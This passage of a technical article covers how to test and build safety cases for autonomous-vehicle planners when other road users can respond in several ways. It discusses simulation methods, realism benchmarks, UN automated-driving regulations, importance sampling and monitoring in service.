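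Newer work extends these ideas but keeps that condition. In *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, Cherenson and Panagou (2026) treat a team's whole mission as one data point, which allows the robots' errors to depend on each other. Their method can guarantee, for example, that in at least 90% of missions four of five robots stay within their error bounds, even after an update. It still needs a limit on how much the errors can change, and the robots form one cooperating team, unlike the strangers a car meets. *When Environments Shift* (2026) considers changes that the ego vehicle doesn't cause, such as denser traffic, poorer visibility or different social norms.

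### Comparing the guarantees

| Approach | What it guarantees | Main assumption | Cost in the examples above |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSS following distance | The rear car won't hit the front car | The front car brakes no harder than the bound | A gap of 34 m at 20 m/s |
| Reachable sets with a fallback | No collision with any motion in the set | Other agents stay within the limits and obey any rules used | Stopping for drivers who would have yielded |
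| Safe control for several intentions | A safe action with a chosen probability at each moment | The list of intentions and its probabilities are right | 10.7 goals instead of 12.0 |
| Conformal prediction | The agent is inside the region in a chosen share of encounters | New encounters resemble the old ones, or differ by a known amount | 1.6 m² with separate modes, 50 m² with one disc |

The first two have no failure rate, but somebody still has to estimate how often real drivers exceed the limits. Conformal prediction starts from a failure rate, and the data it needs grow quickly as that rate falls. With the crash penalty used earlier, the ego vehicle should stop hedging only when it is about 99.9% sure that the other car will yield. A 99.9% region requires at least 999 comparable encounters. All of nuScenes has 351 critical pairs, which is enough for a 99.7% region at most, and only if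 near-ties and easy cases count as comparable.

An engineer can combine the approaches by using conformal regions to choose the plan the car expects to follow, and reachable sets with generous limits to verify the fallback. If an agent leaves its conformal region, the car can still stop. The safety claim then depends on the limits used to verify the fallback, while the quality of the forecast mainly determines how often the car has to use the fallback.

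## Testing and safety cases when other agents can respond in several ways

The limits and probabilities in a safety argument need evidence, and much of it comes from simulation. A simulation needs a model of what the other agents will do. If that model gives each agent only one response, a planner can pass thousands of tests that never include a driver who goes when expected to yield.

### Tests that allow only one response

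Such a test can pass a planner that would crash on the road, and it can fail one that would drive safely.

| Test | How a bad planner can pass | How a good planner can fail | When the shortcut is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | The recorded driver yielded, so the planner never meets one who doesn't | A replayed car hits the ego vehicle where a real driver would have braked | The ego vehicle stays close to its recorded motion, or the others could not react to it |
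| Scripted scenario | Engineers tune the planner to the script | The script contains a move that no driver would make | Each feasible outcome has its own script, with varied timing |
| Simulated drivers with a fixed rule | Every driver brakes at once for a car that cuts in | Drivers ignore a crossing car until it is in their lane | Cars follow each other in one lane |
| Re-running a crash with the other party's motion unchanged | The other driver repeats a move that depended on what the ego vehicle did | The other driver never uses the extra time a better planner gives them | The ego vehicle's new motion differs too late for the other driver to respond |

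A log replay becomes less valid as the ego vehicle departs from its recorded motion. If a planner brakes 1 m/s² harder than the recorded driver did, the ego vehicle is 0.5 m behind its recorded position after one second, 2 m after two and 8 m after four. A driver following it might ignore the first half metre but would respond to 8 m. In the replay, the following vehicle repeats its recorded motion and may hit the ego vehicle from behind.

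A recorded response also depends on how the vehicle that provoked it behaved. In the yield-sign experiment, how often people crossed first depended heavily on which of three programs the automated car followed, so recordings made with one program would be a poor test of either of the others.

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) does let simulated cars react. It sets a car's acceleration to

*a*[1 − (*v*/*v*<sub>0</sub>)⁴ − (*s*\*/*s*)²], with *s*\* = *s*<sub>0</sub> + *vT* + *v*Δ*v*/(2√(*ab*))

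Here *v* is the car's speed, *v*<sub>0</sub> is the speed its driver wants, *s* is the gap to the vehicle ahead, and Δ*v* is the speed at which the gap is closing. The constants are the maximum acceleration *a*, comfortable braking *b*, time gap *T* and minimum distance *s*<sub>0</sub>.

Suppose the ego vehicle cuts in at 5 m/s, 5 m ahead of a car doing 10 m/s. A driver who takes one second to react would hit the ego vehicle before starting to brake. With *a* = 1 m/s², *b* = 2 m/s², *T* = 1.5 s, *s*<sub>0</sub> = 1 m and *v*<sub>0</sub> = 10 m/s, the formula gives immediate braking at 45 m/s², several times what tyres can deliver. Even if the simulator caps braking at 8 m/s², the simulated car easily avoids the crash, so the planner passes a test it should fail.

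At a crossing, the same formula makes the test too hard on the planner. The formula accounts only for the vehicle ahead, so a simulated driver approaching from the side doesn't slow for the ego vehicle until the ego vehicle is in its path.

Replaying crashes has similar problems. In the Las Vegas crash, the other car stopped to let the Zoox robotaxi through. An engineer who replays that car's motion will find that a robotaxi can safely pass in front of it at full speed, although the robotaxi would hit a driver who continued. In the Google bus crash, if new software moves the car out a second earlier, the replayed bus may still hit it, although a real bus driver might have used the extra second to brake.

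### Simulated drivers that vary their responses

Learned simulation agents are forecasting models that run in a loop. At each step, the model moves the other agents a little, the planner being tested moves the ego vehicle, and both receive the updated scene. If an engineer repeats the run from the same start, a simulated driver who yielded in one run may go first in the next.

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) adds agents of this kind to the nuPlan benchmark. Its diffusion model gives each agent's position at each moment its own noise level, so the simulator can insert what has just happened as a low-noise input and revise only the future. To save computation, the simulator scores each agent by its distance, relative speed and difference in heading from the ego vehicle, and only the highest-scoring agents react. The rest follow their logged paths, so an agent that scores too low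 can still drive into the ego vehicle without reacting.

The same planner drove the ego vehicle in 8-second tests with each kind of traffic:

| | Log replay | IDM | Learned agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch with recorded times to collision (lower is better) | – | 6.15 | 1.49 |
| Diversity of paths | 0.988 | 0.841 | 0.987 |
| Other vehicles leaving the drivable area | 4.36% | 0% | 4.79% |
| Collisions between other vehicles | 0.40% | 0.17% | 0.44% |
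| Collisions with the ego vehicle | 1.53% | 2.33% | 1.45% |

IDM traffic was the most orderly but collided with the ego vehicle most often. Peng and colleagues attribute these collisions to IDM's late reactions. The learned agents resembled the recordings much more closely.

The diversity score compares all the paths in the test set, so it measures how much behavior varies between cars, but not whether the same car could respond in several ways to the same scene. Log replay has the highest score, even though it gives every agent exactly one response in each scene. To test whether an agent has several possible responses, an engineer would have to run each scene many times and count how often each agent goes first.

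Learned agents can also reproduce the confusion between observed and chosen actions. In the earlier example of patient and hurried drivers, agents trained on the recordings may behave as if the other driver must be patient whenever the ego vehicle goes. The other driver would then fail to yield in 8% of simulated encounters instead of 40%, and the simulation would understate the danger fivefold.

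### How the Waymo challenge scores realism

The best-known test of such agents is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. A model receives 1.1 seconds of recorded motion and simulates the next 8 seconds (Lu, Zhu and Wang, *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, 2026). It does this 32 times per scene for up to 128 agents (*ECoSim*, 2026).

The scoring uses the 32 simulated futures to estimate how probable the recorded values of features such as speed were. If the agent's recorded speed at some moment was 6 m/s, a simulator whose runs spread between 5 and 10 m/s scores better than one that always predicts 10 m/s. The challenge combines these likelihoods into a score from 0 to 1. Even a perfect simulator would score below 1, because when two outcomes are equally likely, it gives the recorded one a probability of only about half.

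The 2025 version has ten features, according to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025). Four describe motion, three interaction (collisions, distance to the nearest object and time to collision), and three how agents keep to the road and obey traffic lights. The traffic-light feature was new that year. Collisions carry more weight than distance because they are safety-critical failures, according to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026). None of the ten features directly records which agent went first.

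*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* presents SMART-R1, which scored 0.7858 on the 2025 version. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a score of 0.653 for the rule-based simulator SUMO on the 2024 version. The organisers change the features and weights every year, so the difference between the two scores is only a rough measure of progress.

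*RLFTSim* (2026) trains its agents with the realism score as the reward. This targets the score directly, but is unlikely to improve behaviour that the score doesn't measure.

### Why a realistic average can hide rare responses

A simulator can get a high realism score even if its rare responses are unrealistic, because they hardly affect the score. Suppose a simulator never produces a response that occurs in 1% of scenes, and scores zero on one feature in all of those scenes. The average for that feature falls by at most 0.01. If the feature is speed, which has a weight of 0.05, the total score falls by at most 0.0005. Even if the feature had a quarter of the total weight, the total score would fall by at most 0.0025. The 32 runs are also too few to measure such a response, since a correct simulator has a 72% chance of not producing it in any of them.

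*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) gives an example of a model that scores well on average but does worse on rare events. It compares SMART, a model that imitates human driving, with agents that learned by driving against copies of themselves. SMART had the highest realism score, 0.755, compared with 0.725 for the best self-trained agents, but it also had a worse collision rate. A planner tested among SMART's agents could therefore be involved in more crashes that those agents cause. Simulating too few dangerous drivers is the opposite error, and it is harder to notice because nothing goes wrong in the simulation.

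Lu and colleagues note that models which generate motion step by step can favor the dominant patterns and lose variety. Their simulator gives each driver an adjustable style, learned from recorded driving, with components for safety, keeping to the road, speed and acceleration. Speed is easy to adjust because every recorded path contains information about it, but safety is harder because collisions and near misses are sparse and depend on the situation. Lu and colleagues improved control over safety by replacing a fixed danger threshold with a gradual one, so that the model also learns from drivers who came fairly close to a hazard.

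They also warn that a style setting can appear to work for the wrong reason. A simulated driver that stalls in the road may score as slower or safer without resembling any real driver. Engineers who use these settings to create rare responses should therefore check that the motion is physically plausible.

### Planner rankings with replayed and reactive traffic

*MDG* (2025) lists nuPlan scores for several planners on two sets of scenarios. "Reactive" here means IDM traffic:

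| Scenarios and traffic | IDM | GameFormer | Diffusion Planner | PDM-Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14, log replay | 75.60 | 79.94 | 89.87 | 92.84 |
| Val14, reactive | 77.33 | 79.78 | 82.80 | 92.12 |
| Test14, log replay | 70.39 | 83.88 | 89.19 | 90.05 |
| Test14, reactive | 74.42 | 82.05 | 82.93 | 91.63 |

The four planners rank in the same order in every row, but the gaps between them change a lot. On Test14, Diffusion Planner is less than one point behind PDM-Closed under log replay and almost nine points behind with reactive traffic. Its lead over GameFormer shrinks from 5.3 points to 0.9. A developer choosing between two planners a few points apart could easily choose differently if the traffic were simulated differently.

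The reactive cars follow IDM, as does the first planner in the table, and PDM-Closed uses IDM to generate its candidate paths. Both planners may benefit from traffic that follows a formula much like their own, and PDM-Closed also incorporates prior knowledge of how the benchmark awards points. The comparison therefore does not establish that Diffusion Planner handles interaction badly. When Peng and colleagues replaced IDM with learned agents and retested a range of planners, they found that the new traffic showed the advantages of learned planners more clearly.

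Differences in set-up also affect scores. Zhong and colleagues, whose CoPlanner results appeared earlier, reported a score of 75.30 for Diffusion Planner with reactive traffic on what appears to be the same set of scenarios, 7.5 points below the figure here. PDM-Closed has identical scores in both papers. A comparison is therefore most reliable when the same team runs every planner with the same settings and repeats the runs with a second kind of traffic. If the ranking changes, the result depends on an assumption about other drivers.

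### The careful and competent driver

Some simulated responses lead to crashes that no driver could have prevented. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, uses a model of a human driver to separate these crashes from the planner's failures. The system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", according to Lexploria, a legal research site. The regulation applies on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original speed limit was 60 km/h, according to a copy of an amendment on MarkLines, an automotive information service.

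In the case of a car cutting in, the regulation's first model driver perceives a risk once that car has moved 0.375 m sideways. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then builds up to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds. If the other car is 10 m/s slower, the model driver needs a gap of 21 m at the moment of perception:

| Phase | Distance closed |
|---|---|
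| Assessing and reacting, 1.15 s | 11.5 m |
| Building up braking, 0.6 s | 5.5 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 3.9 m |

A cut-in at 25 m is therefore preventable, but one at 15 m is not. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) notes that the regulation expects an automated system to prevent only some of the crashes that a competent human could not prevent.

This model driver has only one reaction time and one way of braking. A driver who responds half a second sooner needs only 16 m, and one who responds half a second later needs 26 m. The choice of model driver therefore determines how many crashes count against the system. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, argues that a reference driver should recognise a risk early enough to avoid an unnecessarily intense response, and should use every manoeuvre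 available. It cites research in which drivers steered when braking alone could not prevent a crash. A model driver that only brakes would make some of those crashes look unpreventable.

The regulation later added a second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) explains that this model brakes gently and early in anticipation of an emergency, to avoid harsh action later. This resembles the contingency plan at the crossing, which slows while both outcomes are still possible.

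The regulation's cut-in requirement also assumes that the other car holds its speed. Under that assumption, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision is more than *v*/12 + 0.35 seconds, where *v* is the speed difference in m/s. At a difference of 10 m/s, this means a gap of 11.8 m. A system that waits 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s² will just avoid the collision. If the car that cut in also brakes, perhaps for a queue ahead, the same response ends in a crash. Traffic that forces a driver to change lane can easily force that driver to slow down too, so a tester should include cut-ins both with and without braking.

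A reference driver needs checking against real drivers before anyone relies on it. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) fitted a published driver model to each of 3,279 human lane changes recorded in highway traffic, then put the model in the same situations. The model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases, and in the rest it kept unrealistic safety margins. The paper did not test the regulation's models, but its method would suit them. The method first checks whether the model chooses the same manoeuvre as the human, then compares timing and distances separately for each manoeuvre. Pooling the manoeuvres could hide an error, since a driver who goes first and one who waits keep different margins.

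### What the 2026 UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted international rules for fully driverless systems in two parallel texts (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is also open to countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

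Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object. The law firm Sidley Austin explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the global regulation has no direct legal effect in the United States, because each country decides whether to write it into its own law.

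According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both texts cover systems that drive without constant human supervision, including those that sometimes ask a person to take over. The manufacturer has to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, using a safety case, which is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. The texts rely more on this safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026).

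The evidence has to combine simulation with track and road tests. Virtual tools must meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). Sidley adds that the manufacturer has to understand the limits of its simulation tools, and that authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests. Even if it models tyres and sensors accurately, a simulator isn't credible for interactive scenes if the other drivers in it always yield. Each of their possible responses has to occur about as often as it does among real drivers.

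The accompanying guidance is more specific about other road users, though it creates no new obligations. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed wording under which representative testing must capture "a sufficiently broad range of real-world behaviours" relevant to where the system operates. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises this and related proposals. Under one of these, a manufacturer can judge its coverage by four criteria, including types of scenario and the system's driving skills, but none is enough alone. The draft regulation itself has an annex with a table of pedestrian, cyclist and animal behaviours.

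A set of tests can cover a broad range of behaviour across scenarios without covering several responses within any one scenario. For example, a manufacturer could test a thousand crossings, with the other car yielding in half and going in half, and never test both responses to the same approach by the ego vehicle. The planner might then do well only because the starting positions revealed which response was coming. An assessor can ask for pairs of runs that start identically, with the other car yielding in one and going in the other.

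Another proposal in the guidance clarifies that an automated vehicle may interact normally with traffic, for example by using an on-ramp or waiting at an unprotected turn, even when others have to adjust their speed. This is sensible, because a vehicle that never relied on cooperation would hardly move in heavy traffic. But a safety case can then include the assumption that others will make room, so the evidence should cover what happens when they don't.

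The human benchmark is still loosely defined. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, complains that the benchmark lacks objective criteria and that making it measurable is still a research problem. Consumer Reports (2026), which advocates stricter oversight, makes nearly the same criticism and wants independent experts to assess the safety case. The two groups disagree about much else, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence of a real gap. Later guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lets manufacturers use reference drivers, measures of behaviour or a combination, and treats none of these as better by default. Two manufacturers could therefore reach different verdicts on the same crash.

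### A test procedure

A tester can allow for several responses in five steps:

1. List the feasible outcomes of each type of encounter, including those that require hard braking.
2. Force each one. Script the other car to go, yield, hesitate or change its mind, and vary the timing.
3. Sample the rest. Run learned agents many times from the same starts, to find responses that nobody listed.
4. Weight the results by exposure, meaning how often each encounter and each response occurs on the road.
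5. Monitor those frequencies in service.

Responses that a test forces on other agents should still look like real driving. *ECoSim* offers one way to do this, by taking the behaviour of an agent in a similar recorded scene and applying it to the controlled agent. The other car should also remain able to brake in an emergency if a real driver would. Otherwise the test has the same flaw as log replay, in which other cars don't react.

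Suppose a tester forces four responses at a crossing, with 1,000 runs each. The figures are invented:

| Other driver's response | Share of encounters | Crashes in 1,000 runs | Estimated crashes per million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yields | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Goes at a steady speed | 20% | 1 | 200 |
| Hesitates, then goes | 9% | 5 | 450 |
| Speeds up late | 1% | 50 | 500 |

The total is 1,150 crashes per million encounters. Without the weights, the tester would find 56 crashes in 4,000 runs, or 14,000 per million, about 12 times too high. A test of only the most common response would find no crashes.

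The first row is also the least certain. With no crashes in 1,000 runs, the true crash rate could still be about 3 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. Because 70% of drivers yield, that rate would add 2,100 crashes per million encounters, more than all the other rows combined. Lowering this upper limit to 100 per million would take about 21,000 runs without a crash. So although it is worth testing rare responses by forcing them, the common response may need the most runs.

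### How many runs are enough

The chance of seeing a response with probability *p* at least once in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 95% gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

rounded up. Suppose that 1% of drivers speed up late and that 1 in 20 of those encounters ends in a crash:

| What the tester wants to see at least once | Chance per run | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
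| The response | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| A crash after it, sampling normally | 1 in 2,000 | 5,990 |
| A crash, with the response raised to half of all runs | 1 in 40 | 119 |
| A crash, with the response forced every time | 1 in 20 | 59 |

The runs have to be independent. Repeating one scene 299 times with different random numbers shows what the simulated drivers do in that scene, but little about what happens at other crossings. If the simulated drivers never speed up late, no number of runs will show that response.

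Seeing one crash doesn't measure the rate. For an estimate with a standard error of 10%, normal sampling needs about 200,000 runs. Importance sampling reduces this by making dangerous responses more common in the simulation and then correcting for the change:

estimated crash rate = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *c*<sub>*i*</sub> *p*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>)/*q*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here *c*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if run *i* ended in a crash and 0 otherwise, *p*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) is the real probability of the response in that run, and *q*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) is the probability the tester gave it. If the tester raises the probability of late acceleration from 1% to 50%, each crash that follows it counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a crash. If crashes happen only after that response, about 3,900 of these runs give the same precision as 200,000 runs at the real probabilities.

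This saving depends on knowing which responses are dangerous. Each crash after one of the other responses would count as 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, or 99 times as much as a crash after late acceleration, so one unexpected crash could dominate the estimate. Any response that can cause a crash also needs a nonzero probability under *q*, or the estimate will leave it out.

The weights can become very uneven across runs in a simulator that chooses two movements per second, because an agent makes 16 choices in 8 seconds. If the tester doubles the probability of every movement along a dangerous path, a run that follows the whole path gets a weight of 1/65,536, while runs that leave it early get much larger weights. It is better to change the probabilities of only one or two decisions, such as whether the driver goes or yields, and leave those of the small movements unchanged.

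Importance sampling needs the real probability *p*, which the simulation can't supply. If 3 of 300 observed drivers sped up late, the 95% interval for the true share is about 0.2% to 2.9%. Even if the 1-in-20 crash risk were known exactly, the crash rate could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 encounters to 1 in 700. Narrowing that range would take more observations of real drivers, not more simulation.

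### Monitoring after release

Monitoring in service can supply those observations. According to Consumer Reports, the draft global rules require manufacturers to notify authorities promptly of critical occurrences, report significant ones soon afterwards and describe broader trends periodically. Consumer Reports also asks for exposure data, such as miles driven with the system engaged.

Miles driven are too coarse a measure for interactions. The safety case needs counts of encounters and responses, because these reveal a wrong assumption well before crashes do. Suppose the safety case assumes that 1% of drivers speed up late at a crossing, and that one in 20 of these late accelerations ends in a crash. If the fleet meets 2,000 drivers at such crossings, the manufacturer should expect 20 late accelerations and one crash. If the true share is 1.75%, it should expect 35 late accelerations and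 1.75 crashes. A count of 35 late accelerations would be very unlikely if the share were 1%, but one or two crashes would be consistent with either share.

Near misses can also give an early warning. A European Commission presentation from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), reported tests of simple indicators on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, while time to collision had an AUC of 0.832. Neither indicator shows which driver was expected to yield, so the manufacturer should store the forecast alongside them. It also has to restart the count of responses after any software update that changes how the vehicle approaches a crossing.
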